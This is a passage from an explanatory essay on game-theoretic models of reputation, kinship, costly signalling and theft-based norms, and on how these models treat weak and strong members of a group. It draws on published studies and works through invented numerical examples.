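For brothers of equal ability, this limit is 0.67, so each would bear a cost of up to 2 to give Dmitri a benefit of 3. If Ivan is four times as able as Alyosha, the limit drops to 0.56. At a hundred times, it is barely above 0.5, almost what it would be if Ivan decided alone. Agreement between helpers therefore raises the limit least when one is far more able than the other, because the less able one's contribution is too small to be worth bargaining for. Adding helpers raises the limit, to 0.75 when three equally able brothers help a fourth.

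If the brothers can break their agreement, the stronger one is tempted to promise help and then withhold it after the weaker one has contributed. The agreement must then rely on direct reciprocity between the two helpers, and the limit depends on how likely they are to face the same choice again. If there are no further rounds, the limit falls back to 0.5.

### How kinship can weaken cooperation

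Relatedness doesn't always make cooperation easier among unequal people. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, studied direct reciprocity between relatives who differ in the cost and benefit of the help they give. Each player values the partner's payoff at R times their own. A player whose ratio of cost to benefit is below R gains by helping even if the partner never helps in return.

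In the paper's simulations, both players can give 3, at a cost of 0.5 to the more productive player and 1 to the less productive one. Their cost-to-benefit ratios are therefore about 0.17 and 0.33. For these values, the table uses the paper's formulas to show the most cooperative stable outcome at each level of relatedness. Players who help conditionally follow the Grim strategy, and w is again the chance of a further round.

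| Relatedness R | More productive player | Less productive player | Lowest w for mutual help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | helps conditionally | helps conditionally | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | helps conditionally | helps conditionally | 0.24 |
| 0.17 to 0.33 | always helps | never helps | none |
| Above 0.33 | always helps | always helps | 0 |

A little relatedness makes mutual help easier to sustain. At intermediate levels of relatedness, however, the more productive player would lose by carrying out a threat to stop helping, because this player gives up so little that helping a relative is worthwhile even without return. The less productive player knows this and gives nothing. The more productive player then loses 0.5 per round while the other gains 3, and their combined gain falls from 4.5 to 2.5.

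Zhang and colleagues checked this by simulating populations on 200 islands of ten individuals each, where less movement between islands meant more relatedness within them. As R rose from 0 to 0.2, the share of cooperative acts dropped from about 70% to 20%, then slowly recovered to 50% as R rose further. The 20% low was well below the 50% that would result if the productive always helped and the others never did. The simulations support the predicted decline, though not its exact size. For groups of more than two, the analysis predicts that full cooperation becomes impossible when R exceeds all but the highest of the members' cost-to-benefit ratios.

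This doesn't contradict Jones, because the two models use different threats. In direct reciprocity, only the partner can punish a refusal, and a partner who cares about the offender may not want to. In Jones's model, many third parties withhold help because their norm prescribes it. He doesn't ask whether withholding would be worthwhile for them, and for very strong people it might not be. A donor of ability 100 who gives 1 has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.01, so even a relatedness of 0.06 would make helping an offender worthwhile. Relatives that strong would help the weak without concern for their own reputation, but they would also find it hard to refuse offenders.

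The failure that Zhang and colleagues describe does not harm a recipient who has nothing to give. Mutual help breaks down because the less productive partner stops contributing, but a helpless partner has no contribution to withdraw and still receives help. The loss falls on groups whose weaker members could have contributed something useful. Zhang and colleagues note that R can also stand for altruism between unrelated people, so the same problem could arise wherever strong people care about weaker ones.

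### Credit for cost and credit for benefit

Onlookers in Jones's basic model see how much a gift is worth to the recipient, but not how much of a sacrifice it is for the donor. In the version of generalized reciprocity he uses to simulate mixed groups, they also know something about the sacrifice, so a weak person who finds it hard to give earns more credit than a strong person who gives the same amount easily. In support, Jones cites the Gospel of Mark, where a poor widow's two small coins count for more than the large gifts of the rich.

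When onlookers know how much donors sacrifice, weak recipients benefit as well as weak donors, because the strong have less reason to pose as weaker. In the three-person example, the norm under which the strong give 1 to medium people and 0.75 to the helpless failed because a strong person did better by posing as medium. But the poser sacrifices only a quarter of what a medium person would to give the same gifts. If onlookers noticed this often enough to reduce what he receives by more than about 18%, he would do better to be honest. The more generous norm would then be stable, and everyone except the strong would be better off than under the earlier one.

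The choice between the two kinds of credit matters a lot for weak donors. If credit depends on benefit alone, people with abilities of 1 and 100 who each give 1 earn the same credit, although the cost to the weaker one is a hundred times as high. If it depends on cost alone, the stronger one must give 10 to earn the credit the weaker one earns by giving 1. People with no ability at all can't earn either kind by helping, so they still depend on what others gain by helping them.

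However, giving donors credit only for their sacrifice would reward the wrong things. A donor of ability 100 sacrifices 1 in total whether he gives 1 to each of a hundred people or 10 to a single person. He would get the same credit for both, although the first does ten times as much good. He could even earn credit by choosing a way to help that requires needless sacrifice. Onlookers also cannot judge a donor's sacrifice unless they already know something about his ability, which they were supposed to learn from his reputation.

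People do seem to give helpers credit for sacrifice. Johnson (2018), in *Dimensions of Altruism*, found across five studies that people judge a helper mainly by how much the helper gave up, which they treat as a sign of moral character, rather than by how much others benefited. *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving* reports the same preference when people know nothing else about the helper, but finds that sacrifice matters much less once they know the helper's reputation. If this carries over to small communities where everyone knows everyone, weak helpers may get less extra credit there than they would under Jones's norm. These studies also concern character, whereas reputation in Jones's model is an estimate of ability, so a strong person who gives something he will hardly miss may prove his ability without seeming kind.

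Most onlookers may be unable to make fine distinctions between gifts. *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism (2020)* argues, with five experiments, that donors pay little attention to how much good their gifts do because other people tend not to reward effectiveness. Social rewards tend to depend on behaviour that is well defined and easy to observe. In Jones's model, a strong person has to give more than a weak one to keep a high reputation. If onlookers only notice whether someone gave, a person with an ability of 100 can earn full credit with a gift of 0.5 and has no reputational reason to give 5.

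How easy it is to help also affects how people judge a refusal. In an experiment reported in Psychological Science, toddlers preferred the more competent of two characters who had refused to help, but inferred that the less competent one was nicer. Helping would have been easier for the competent one, so the refusal suggested a lack of goodwill. If adults judge in the same way, strong people will earn little praise for help that is easy to give but much blame for withholding it. They could still have a strong incentive to help, since that depends on how much better their reputation would be after helping than after refusing.

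## Helping the weak as a display of strength

Observers may favour a helper because his act shows that he follows the norm or because it shows his ability. Jones's model combines the two, since people estimate a helper's ability but then give him what the norm prescribes. Observers who care only about ability don't need a norm. They seek out the helper because a strong ally or mate is worth having, or they avoid conflict with him because they would probably lose.

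Such responses could give even strong people a reason to help. Strong people rarely need help themselves, so they have little to gain under an inclusive norm, but they may still want a spouse, political allies, or rivals who back down.

A costly signal is a display that only the able can manage. The standard example is the peacock's train, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi explained as a handicap that weak males couldn't bear. He thought that animals also gain prestige by helping their group, for instance by mobbing predators. The word "costly" is slightly misleading because, as Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) point out in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, cost alone doesn't make a signal honest. A signal is honest if the able would gain more than they lose by sending it and others would not.

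### How reciprocity can turn into generosity

*The overlooked signaling component of nonsignaling behavior* (Lotem, Wagner and Balshine-Earn, 1999) explains how helping could become a signal without starting as one. In its example, three birds are equally related to a breeding pair and can help it raise its young. If the benefit, weighted by relatedness as in Hamilton's rule, is 1 and the birds would lose 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 in fitness by helping, the two fitter birds help and the third doesn't, although none of them is trying to impress anyone. Helping therefore correlates with quality, as it also does in reciprocity, because a fitter individual loses less by giving the same help.

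Others in the group can now judge an individual's quality by how much it helps. For example, two males who defend a territory together can judge each other's fighting ability without fighting each other. Once observers pay attention to helping, it benefits individuals to help more than they otherwise would. Even poor-quality individuals may help slightly more, to show that they aren't the worst.

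In a 2003 model by Lotem and colleagues, individuals in a high-quality or a low-quality state play a reciprocity game, and helping also brings them a signalling benefit outside the game. If this benefit exceeds the cost of helping only for high-quality individuals, there is an evolutionarily stable outcome in which high-quality individuals help unconditionally and low-quality individuals either defect or play tit-for-tat.

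Suppose that the signalling benefit of helping is 0.6, and that helping takes 0.3 from a strong individual and 1 from a weak one. A strong individual gains 0.3 overall from each act of help, even if the recipient never returns it. A weak one loses 0.4 without a return, so the weak help only when a return is likely enough. If the signalling benefit were below 0.3, the strong would also need a return. If it were above 1, everybody would gain by helping, but observers could no longer tell from it who is strong and would have no reason to keep rewarding it.

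Helping someone who can't repay still signals the donor's strength, just as it still earns the donor the full reward under an inclusive norm. But an inclusive norm works only if others penalise people who refuse to help, whereas donors who help to display strength would do so even without that penalty.

### What keeps the display honest

In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) derived the signalling benefit from what observers gain. In their model, each of n group members can provide a benefit g to every other member. Doing so lowers his own payoff by c if he is strong and by c′ if he is weak. Nobody can see directly who is strong. Each member then picks one ally, and gains more if that ally is strong. A member gains v from every person who picks him, and any number of people can pick the same member. The game is played only once, which rules out reciprocity.

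Suppose that only the strong provide the benefit and that everyone picks an ally from among the providers. If s is again the share of strong people, each provider attracts 1/s allies on average. The display is then honest if

c < v/s < c′.

With v = 1 and s = 0.4, a provider gains 2.5 from allies. If c = 1 and c′ = 4, the strong have a net gain of 1.5, while a weak person who imitated them would have a net loss of 1.5. If only one person in five is strong (s = 0.2), the gain from allies rises to 5, and the weak do better by imitating. A shortage of strong people therefore increases the reward for helping, whereas under an inclusive norm it reduces it. If the shortage is severe enough, the weak also help, and helping is no longer a reliable sign of strength.

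Even when the condition holds, a group can remain without the signal, because nobody gains by displaying strength if nobody is watching for it. Gintis and colleagues suggest that chance or kinship could start the process. In a group of 40 with a relatedness of 0.06, as in Jones's simulations, a benefit of 0.5 to each of the other 39 members adds up to 1.17 when weighted by relatedness. This is more than the 1 that the provider loses by helping, so helping spreads even before anyone treats it as a signal. Once observers treat it as one, the display can persist after unrelated people arrive.

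### Competing for partners

Roberts and colleagues call the wider process reputation-based partner choice. People build a reputation by helping, then choose partners for relationships that benefit both sides. They compete for the best partners, so how much they help compared with others matters, and the amounts can escalate. Gilbert Roberts called this competitive altruism in 1998, though he and his colleagues now prefer "competitive helping". The table lists the main differences from indirect reciprocity.

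| | Indirect reciprocity | Reputation-based partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the reward | What the helper has done | What the helper will probably be worth as a partner |
| Form of the reward | Help that costs the giver something | A relationship from which both gain |
| Must the original act benefit its recipient? | Yes | No |
| Must helpers refuse people who don't help? | Yes | No |
| Does help escalate? | No | Yes |

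In indirect reciprocity, somebody has to give something up to reward the helper. The explanation in the second row avoids this problem, because an observer who chooses a good partner is acting in their own interest.

Experiments support this account. People contribute more to a common good when others can see it, and even more when they know that the onlookers will choose partners afterwards. Those who contribute more then get more profitable partnerships. On charity websites, men who see that other men have given large amounts to an attractive female fundraiser respond by giving large amounts themselves. But Roberts and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes hide their good deeds, perhaps because an obvious display makes the helper look calculating.

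### What the weak gain and lose

Strong individuals may help the weak in order to show their own strength, and then choose each other as partners. Whether the weak benefit overall depends on how much they gain from this help and on what they lose when others can tell who is strong.

The model of Gintis and colleagues gives a rough estimate of when a weak member benefits from the signal. If members pick allies at random when there is no signal, he attracts one ally on average and gains v. When strong members signal, nobody picks him, but he receives g from each of them. In a group of 40 with s = 0.4 and v = 1, 16 members are strong, so he loses 1 and gains 16g, which leaves him better off if g is above about 0.06. If each strong member helped only one randomly chosen person instead of the whole group, g would have to be above 2.4.

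These figures leave out a further gain that comes from letting the weak pick strong allies, which is possible only because a strong member may have any number of allies. If people pair off instead, the most helpful are likely to end up with each other, as Roberts and colleagues expect. In *Altruism, Partner Choice, and Fixed-Cost Signaling*, helpers likewise use a signal to find one another for long-term relationships. The signal can be reliable because those relationships are worth more to helpers than to non-helpers. A person who is willing but unable to help would have little to offer in one.

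The same sorting can occur even if donors only choose whom to help. In his 2015 simulations, Roberts scored each recipient's last act as 1 for helping and −1 for refusing. The people who received help averaged −0.13 when donors met recipients at random and 0.92 when donors could choose. When Roberts let choosiness evolve, only about half of the population became choosy, and cooperation settled at 88%. The other half might still help some people whom choosy donors pass over, but this version of the simulation didn't include anyone who was unable to help.

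Johnson and Smirnov (2018), in *Inequality as information*, studied agents who choose partners by wealth. Each generation plays two to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to help each other. Agents with the strategy COEQUALS ("cooperate with equals") pick the partner whose accumulated payoff is closest to their own, and always help. The other agents either always help or always defect, and their partners are random.

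Every simulation began with only defectors, but in 79% of 5,000 runs, a majority of agents were following COEQUALS by the 400th generation. This rarely happened if its followers could see the wealth of less than a tenth of the population. The strategy works because defectors become richer than the people they exploit, so agents with similar wealth have probably behaved in similar ways. It was also fairly robust against imitators who started to defect late in a generation, because defecting changed their wealth and made them detectable.

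All agents in this model can give the same amount, so their wealth reflects their conduct. If abilities differed, the same rule could penalise people for being weak. Suppose help has a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1, without the random variation in the original simulations. Two able cooperators who meet in the first round end up with 2 each. If one partner is unable to help, he ends up with 3 and the helper with −1. In the next round, cooperators with 2 will choose each other over either of these two. Helping the weak therefore makes a cooperator less likely to find good partners, the opposite of what happens when help is a signal of strength.

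### Help that costs the strong almost nothing

Help can be an honest display of strength even when the strong give up almost nothing, because the condition for an honest display allows c to be zero, or even negative if the strong benefit directly from helping. The important quantity is c′, what a weak person would have to give up to imitate them. The table applies the condition with v = 1.

| Cost to the strong c | Cost to the weak c′ | Shares of strong people at which the display is honest |
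|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% to 50% |
| 0.01 | 4 | Above 25% |
| 0.01 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | None |

If helping takes little from the strong, the display is honest over a wider range of conditions, as long as the weak would still find it hard to imitate. The signal also emerges more easily, because the first helpers lose little before others notice them. If helping becomes easy for everybody, as in the last row, it no longer shows who is strong. If almost everyone is strong, observers have little reason to watch, because they can do nearly as well by picking allies at random.

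Help that costs the donor little can thus remain a signal, but the donor may not give much. In Jones's formula, a gift of size b costs the donor b²/a, where a is the donor's ability. Suppose that two people compete for allies worth 2.5 to the winner. For a rival of ability 1, any gift above 1.58 would cost more than the allies are worth. A competitor of ability 100 can therefore outdo him with a gift of 1.6, at a cost of about 0.03, and has no reason to give more. Against a rival of ability 25, whose limit is 7.9, he would have to give about 8. The size of the gift depends on the strength of the closest rival, so someone far stronger than everyone else needs to give relatively little.

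A strong person has less to prove by helping the weak if everybody already knows how strong he is. Gintis and colleagues define quality as something that matters to others but that they find hard to assess directly. When quality is obvious, observers learn nothing new about it by watching who helps, however much easier helping is for the strong than for others.

Observers may still want to know whether the strong person is well disposed towards them, but help that requires little sacrifice is poor evidence of that. In the model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, with b = 2 and c = 1, only people with a patience of 0.5 or more are trustworthy. But if contributing means giving up only 0.01, everyone with a patience of at least 0.005 will do it under the rigid norm, so observers learn almost nothing about whom to trust. Such help can prove ability without proving that the helper would make a serious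 sacrifice for somebody else.

### Why the display should take the form of help

A display of strength can work without doing any good. The benefit g doesn't appear in the condition for an honest signal, and Gintis and colleagues note that it could be zero or negative. Some Meriam men in the Torres Strait practise a kind of spearfishing that takes great skill but yields little food. The Kwakiutl sometimes destroyed goods at competitive feasts, and people can also show strength by bullying. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, contributions can likewise earn trust even if they benefit no one, as with some displays of loyalty.

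Helping may have become a signal of strength because, as Lotem, Wagner and Balshine-Earn describe, individuals already helped for other reasons and the fitter ones helped more. Observers could therefore judge fitness by noticing who helped more. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this kind of history could explain why signals take a cooperative form. It doesn't explain why the help should go to the weak, since reciprocity would have directed most of it to people who could return it.

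One of the three reasons Gintis and colleagues give for why helpful displays could displace useless ones is that a person who provides a lot for the group may also provide more for his allies. A good hunter who shares his surplus, for example, might also feed his partner's children. Observers then have reason to prefer the display with the largest benefit, which could favour the weak, because the same sack of grain does more good for a hungry family than for a well-fed one. But observers have to notice the benefit, and the studies of ineffective altruism suggest that they often don't.

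Observers may also prefer whoever has given them the most, which has no downside for them if the candidates are otherwise equal. The weak gain from this only if the strong want them as allies. If the strong compete only for other strong allies, they will give to those people instead.

The third reason is that help may draw a larger audience. Suppose that the potential allies are together worth 2.5, and that 40% of them would watch a feat of spearfishing but 90% would come to a feast. The feast brings 2.25 and the spearfishing 1, so the feast is the better display if it requires less than 1.25 in extra sacrifice. The weak may be fed along with everyone else at a feast, but a private visit to a sick neighbour doesn't draw a larger audience. The evidence for this mechanism is ambiguous. In one chimpanzee population, the number of fertile females present best predicted how often males hunted,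 and in another it was the number of adult males. Both findings fit a display to an audience, but the researchers proposed that males exchanged meat for sex and for support in conflicts.

*Cooperating to show that you care* proposes that making a sacrifice to help someone shows how much the helper values the recipient, rather than how strong the helper is. A good hunter who shares her catch signals that she depends on the others for the advantages of living in a group, which makes them more willing to trust her. This motive for helping could protect weak members whose presence makes the group safer, even if they can't return any particular favour. But the theory gives a strong person no reason to help people he doesn't depend on at all.

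Finally, a display can harm the people it is supposed to help. In *Status, signalling and the handicap principle*, Collins quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who writes that some of Zahavi's birds gain status by forcing food on others, and that the recipients lose more in status than they gain in food. Hanson thinks sympathy from high-status people often works the same way. Collins would describe the birds differently, because he thinks their behaviour gives accurate information about their quality. Neither offers measurements, but such harm is consistent with the model of Gintis and colleagues. With the numbers used earlier, weak members who gain nothing from choosing allies themselves are worse off when g is below about 0.06, because the help no longer makes up for the allies they lose.

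## Refraining from harm instead of giving help

Strong people can also rob, cheat or injure weak ones, and a reputation for leaving others alone is different from a reputation for generosity. When reputation depends on helping, a bedridden man who can't bring his neighbour a sack of grain may seem mean, because observers may mistake his inability for a refusal. He can't steal the grain either, and this looks like restraint when reputation depends on not exploiting people.

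Observers can also judge harm more easily than a failure to help. A theft is an event they can see, but to blame someone for not helping, they must notice that nothing happened and agree that this person was responsible for acting. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich argue in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* that reputations for not exploiting others could therefore have come first in human evolution, before people could keep track of missed opportunities to help.

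### How theft can enforce a norm

In negative indirect reciprocity, anyone who exploits a person in good standing falls into bad standing. People can exploit those in bad standing without losing reputation, so everyone has a reason to stay in good standing.

Villagers on Yasawa, a Fijian island, reliably turn up to clean the village, put up buildings and prepare feasts. In experiments, they rarely give up money to punish others. But if someone keeps failing to contribute to village life, gossip damages his reputation, and people may start stealing crops from his garden. The thieves are often people who already had a grudge against him. The community would normally investigate such thefts, but it ignores them when he is the victim.

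Most forms of punishment leave the punisher worse off, so it is hard to explain why anyone would punish. In this mechanism, punishers keep what they steal. Chudek's doctoral thesis, *Negative indirect reciprocity*, had proposed it to solve a related problem, the temptation to hoard valuable knowledge and deceive those who want to learn.

### The theft game and the contribution game

Each round of the model is either a theft game, with probability 1 − ρ, or a contribution game, with probability ρ. In the theft game, everyone has a chance to take something from a random other person. The thief gains T and the victim loses L. In the contribution game, everyone can give up c to provide a public benefit b, for instance by bringing food to a feast.

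Stealing from someone in good standing gives the thief a bad reputation. Refraining from theft earns no credit because nobody notices it, so a person who has lost good standing can regain it only by contributing. The last column of the table applies the model's payoff formulas to an invented example with T = 2, L = 5, c = 1 and ρ = 0.5, in which nearly everyone is a reputational cooperator and mistakes are very rare.

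| Strategy | Steals from people in good standing | Contributes | Payoff per round, compared with reputational cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational cooperator | no | yes | 0 |
| Mafioso | yes | yes | −0.25 |
| Obligate defector | yes | no | −1 |
| Stingy | no | no | −2 |

All four strategies involve stealing from people in bad standing. Bhui and colleagues leave out the strategy of never stealing because someone who followed it would have the same reputation as a reputational cooperator but would miss the gains from these thefts, which carry no penalty.

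Defectors save c whenever they could contribute. In the theft game they gain T but also lose L, since they are always in bad standing and everybody steals from them. Cooperators do better than defectors if

(1 − ρ) × (L − T) > ρ × c.

Stingy players are easier to resist, because people rob them just as often and they steal less in return. Mafiosos contribute like everyone else, and each contribution restores their reputation until their next theft. They are in bad standing for only a share 1 − ρ of the time, so cooperators do better if

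(1 − ρ) × L > T.

Both conditions require L to be larger than T. Bhui and colleagues call exploitation inefficient when victims lose more than exploiters gain, and they find that the norm can be stable only in that case. If thieves gained everything their victims lost, people who robbed each other would be no worse off on average than people who lived in peace.

The second condition also depends on how often thieves can restore their reputation by contributing. L must be at least about 1.1 times T if one round in ten offers a chance to contribute, twice T if one in two does, and five times T if four in five do. A community that forgives any theft in return for a contribution to the next feast gives its members little protection against theft.

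Mistakes make the requirements stricter. Suppose that observers miss one contribution in ten, mistake restraint for theft one time in ten, and blame nine in ten of the people who seem not to have contributed. At ρ = 0.5, cooperators are then in good standing about 84% of the time, and L must be 2.4 times T instead of twice T. Blaming people who don't contribute makes cooperation less stable, because defectors already have a bad reputation and the blame mostly falls on cooperators whose contributions went unnoticed. If observers rarely blame people for not contributing, missed contributions can even help cooperators against mafiosos, because mafiosos need a reliable way to regain good standing more than cooperators do.

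Like the norms for helping, this one has to become fairly common before it benefits those who follow it. According to the formulas in the *Supplemental Materials for “How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation”*, cooperators in the invented example must make up a third of the population to do better than defectors, and about three quarters to do better than mafiosos. If only one round in ten offers a chance to contribute, these shares drop to about 4% and 20%. This supports the idea that the norm was easiest to establish early on, before people looked for ways to improve their reputations. The norm still can't start from a few scattered cooperators among defectors, unless cooperators meet each other often enough for the benefits of their contributions to outweigh what they give up.

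### When the victim cannot retaliate

In the model, everyone is equally easy to rob, so L is both what a victim loses and what a thief risks losing. Among unequal people, these two losses differ. A strong thief is deterred by what others could take from him, regardless of how much he harms a weak victim.

In this example with invented numbers, a strong person gains T each time he takes from weak people who are in good standing but cannot retaliate. While he is in bad standing, he can expect to lose H to third parties in each theft game. H depends on how many people can take from him and how much each can take. Half of the rounds offer a chance to contribute, observers learn of every theft, and contributing reduces his payoff by only 0.1. By the condition for mafiosos, he does better to leave the weak alone if H is more than twice T. The table shows his average net gain per theft game if he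 exploits the weak while continuing to contribute.

| Gain from exploiting a weak person, T | H = 5 | H = 1 | H = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.49 | −0.49 | +0.005 |
| 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.995 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +2.995 |

Where the number is negative, third parties protect the weak, who can do nothing themselves. A threat of 5 protects them from someone who would gain 1, but not from someone who would gain 3. When the gain is only 0.01, a threat of 1 is more than enough.

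The result depends on thefts becoming known. If observers learn of only one theft in five, the strong person is in bad standing a sixth of the time instead of half, so H must be more than six times T to deter theft. With a gain of 1 and a threat of 5, exploitation then leaves the strong person better off by about 0.17.

Even weak people can pose this threat. Many who have no help to withhold may still be able to steal a chicken or damage a fence, and ten people who each take 0.5 pose the same threat as one who takes 5. Bhui and colleagues add that repeated theft tends to hurt more each time, as the victim runs out of food, whereas repeated help does less and less good. Shared exploitation is therefore a powerful threat against people with small reserves, though a rich person will hardly notice the first few losses.

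Bhui and colleagues expect exploitation to be inefficient when the strong and healthy steal from the weak, the old and the sick. In their model, this inefficiency deters theft because a thief who falls into bad standing faces the same loss. As with mutual insurance, it can also deter a strong person who expects to become weak. Suppose he loses 1 per theft game while healthy and 9 while ill. If he is ill half of the time, his average loss, H, is 5, and he has good reason not to take 1 from someone else. If he never falls ill, H is 1, and he gains by taking it.

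### When nobody can rob the strong

In the last column of the table, third parties can take almost nothing from the strong person, perhaps because he has guards or keeps his wealth where nobody can reach it. Bad standing then harms him so little that exploitation leaves him better off even if he gains only 0.01 by it. A small gain makes restraint easier to enforce, but third parties must still be able to threaten him with a larger loss. He also has no reason to contribute, since he would give up 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.01.

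Someone nobody can harm has little use for a reputation for refraining from harm, just as someone who rarely needs help has little use for a reputation for helping. But people who don't need help can often still be harmed. A farmer with a full barn may never need his neighbours' grain but still lose a great deal if they stop respecting his property. Fear of theft can restrain him from harming them, even though the prospect of help gives him no reason to be generous. If he can also defend the barn against everybody, that restraint fails, unless he wants something else that others can refuse him, as sellers want buyers' custom.

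### Whether the weak are in good standing

In the model by Bhui and colleagues, third parties protect only victims in good standing, meaning people with enough friends, allies or connections that others care how they are treated. Third parties would therefore protect a popular invalid but not a friendless one. Bhui and colleagues suggest that schoolyard bullying may work this way.

People who can never contribute may start out in good standing and never steal, but a single false accusation ruins their reputation for good, because only a contribution could restore it. After that, anyone can steal from them without penalty. If observers mistake restraint for theft one time in ten and half of the rounds are theft games, they lose their reputation after about 20 rounds on average, or sooner if observers also blame people for not contributing. The model therefore treats people who cannot contribute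 the same as those who refuse to.

People who can't contribute could recover from a false accusation if a bad reputation faded with time, or if observers gave credit for a long record without theft. Giving that credit would require observers to notice restraint, which Bhui and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming. In the earliest stage they envisage, people regain good standing only by luck, which at least gives the weak the same chance as everyone else.

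### Evidence from four Colombian communities

In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern among 496 people in four rural communities. The players saw photographs of the adults in their community, with a coin on each, and could secretly take any of the coins. In other games, they could give money away or spend it to reduce somebody else's earnings. They also marked the people they considered especially generous or selfish.

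In all four communities, players were more likely to take from people they personally considered selfish and less likely to take from those they considered generous. Shared reputations, which the theory requires, had a less consistent effect. People with a general reputation for generosity lost fewer coins, but people with a general reputation for selfishness reliably lost more only in the smallest community. In the other three, players were more likely to spend their own money to punish people with a selfish reputation. People who took from many others were no more likely than others to be punished this way.

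Redhead and colleagues call the evidence for negative indirect reciprocity mixed. Their study is correlational, and since the choices were secret, it can't show whether fear for one's reputation prevents theft. But players often spent several minutes on the taking game, and some explained their choices aloud, saying they took from the wealthy, especially the stingy, and spared those most in need. This suggests need can protect people even without a good reputation. That protection may matter, because Redhead and colleagues think neighbours are likely to see the poorest as selfish when they just lack the means to be generous.

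Exploitation can also spread regardless of reputation. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, studied people who lose something to one person and then take from another. If such people choose the easiest target, the weak will suffer most, whatever their reputation.

### What restraint leaves out

A norm against exploitation forbids the strong from taking a weak person's food but doesn't require them to feed him if he is starving. Someone who owns nothing gains little from it beyond physical safety. In the earlier example, a weak person received 2.5 per round under an inclusive norm, but under a norm of restraint alone, nobody has to give him anything.

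The contribution game can add an obligation to give, but the recipients don't have to be weak. People restore their standing by doing whatever pleases their community, which may mean feeding the hungry, chasing away predators or resting on the Sabbath. If cooperators meet each other no more often than chance, b doesn't affect whether the norm is stable, and the threat of theft can sustain customs that help nobody or do harm. Bhui and colleagues expect useful customs to win out over time, partly because groups with them do better in competition with other groups.

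A community could use the same threat to make people help the weak, by letting others rob anyone who refuses. That would give the farmer with the full barn a reason to share his grain, but it would not sway a strong person whom nobody can rob.

Restraint can also be a larger sacrifice than helping. Someone who would give up only 0.01 to feed a poor neighbour might gain 3 by seizing the neighbour's land. With a threat of 5 and the other numbers as before, he would take the land. The community would need a threat of more than 6 to stop him, although a far smaller one could get him to provide the food.

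## How people treat richer and poorer partners

Most assessment rules in the models only need to separate donors who helped from donors who didn't, because every gift is the same size. When people have unequal means, observers also need a way to compare gifts. Someone who gives 40 out of 200 gives more than someone who gives 30 out of 60, but a smaller share. If observers credit the amount, poor people can't earn the same reputation as rich people by giving the same share.

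### The amount or the share

Hackel and Zaki (2018), in *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, tested how people judge such gifts. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality* describes the design. The experimenters gave some online participants 200 points and others 60, to be converted to cash later. These givers repeatedly chose to share either 20% or 50% of their points with a future participant. Over a series of rounds, other participants, the recipients, then chose which giver to interact with. They saw how many points the giver had in each round and how many the giver shared, so they could work out the percentage.

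In a surprise task at the end, recipients could share points with the givers. They had the same number of points to divide with each giver and no strategic reason to favour rich ones. They gave more to givers who had shared half of their points, but also more to rich givers than to equally generous poor ones.

The table shows how much credit each kind of giver would earn if recipients looked only at the share given, only at the amount, or at both equally. The highest share and the highest amount each count as 1, and the amounts are calculated as if givers gave from the full 200 or 60 points.

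| Giver | Points given | Share only | Both equally | Amount only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, shares 50% | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rich, shares 20% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Poor, shares 50% | 30 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poor, shares 20% | 12 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

If recipients had judged givers only by the share they gave, the givers' wealth would have made no difference. The two main findings fit either of the last two columns, which differ in whether a generous poor giver or a stingy rich one ranks higher. Under this scoring, the stingy rich giver ranks higher only if the amount given makes up more than about 86% of the judgment. A much smaller weight on the amount is enough to rank a rich giver above an equally generous poor one.

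### How a preference for the rich can arise from learning

Hackel and Zaki explain the results with a reinforcement-learning model, in which people learn from the rewards they receive. In the standard form of such models, a person has a running estimate of what each partner is worth and corrects it after every encounter:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.3, the estimates start at zero, and two givers each share half of what they have. After three rounds, a recipient who learns from the points received would value the giver of 100 at about 66 and the giver of 30 at about 20. A recipient who learns from the share given would have the same estimate for both.

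People differed in how much weight they put on money and on generosity, and those who put more weight on money favoured wealthy givers the most. This correlation supports the explanation but can't prove that people's way of learning caused the preference. If the explanation is right, people can favour the rich without admiring wealth or hoping for future favours, just because a gift of 100 is more rewarding to receive than a gift of 30.

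The finding seems to conflict with Johnson's studies, in which people judged helpers mainly by what they had given up. One possible reason is that the recipients in this experiment had repeatedly experienced the gifts themselves, whereas someone who only hears about a gift may find it easier to consider what it meant to the giver. People may also switch between the two standards when it suits them. Rich players did this in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, sometimes matching the share the poorer player gave and sometimes only the amount.

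### From a small gap in ratings to a large gap in income

In a second experiment, recipients rated the givers from one to five stars instead of giving points back, believing that the ratings would help future investors decide whom to trust. Rich givers again did better than equally generous poor ones. The Association for Psychological Science reports that among givers who never shared 50%, the rich averaged 0.8 stars more than the poor. Investors then chose the giver with the highest rating 93% of the time.

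How much this harms poor givers depends on how others use the ratings. In the earlier example, a helper gives up 1 and a good reputation brings 2.5. If a poor person's lower rating reduced that return by a fifth, he would still get 2, and helping would still be worthwhile. But if he competes with one equally generous rich person for a partner who picks the higher-rated candidate 93% of the time, his expected return drops to 0.175, and he would do better to keep what he has. So where people compete for partners, a modest bias in judgment could remove a poor person's reason to help.

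This bias undermines the assumption that the same conduct earns everyone the same reputation. It also reverses the norm in Jones's simulations, under which a weak person who finds it hard to give earns extra credit. The difference in wealth was small compared with some that the models allow, and a larger difference might produce a larger bias.

### Whether reputation creates inequality by itself

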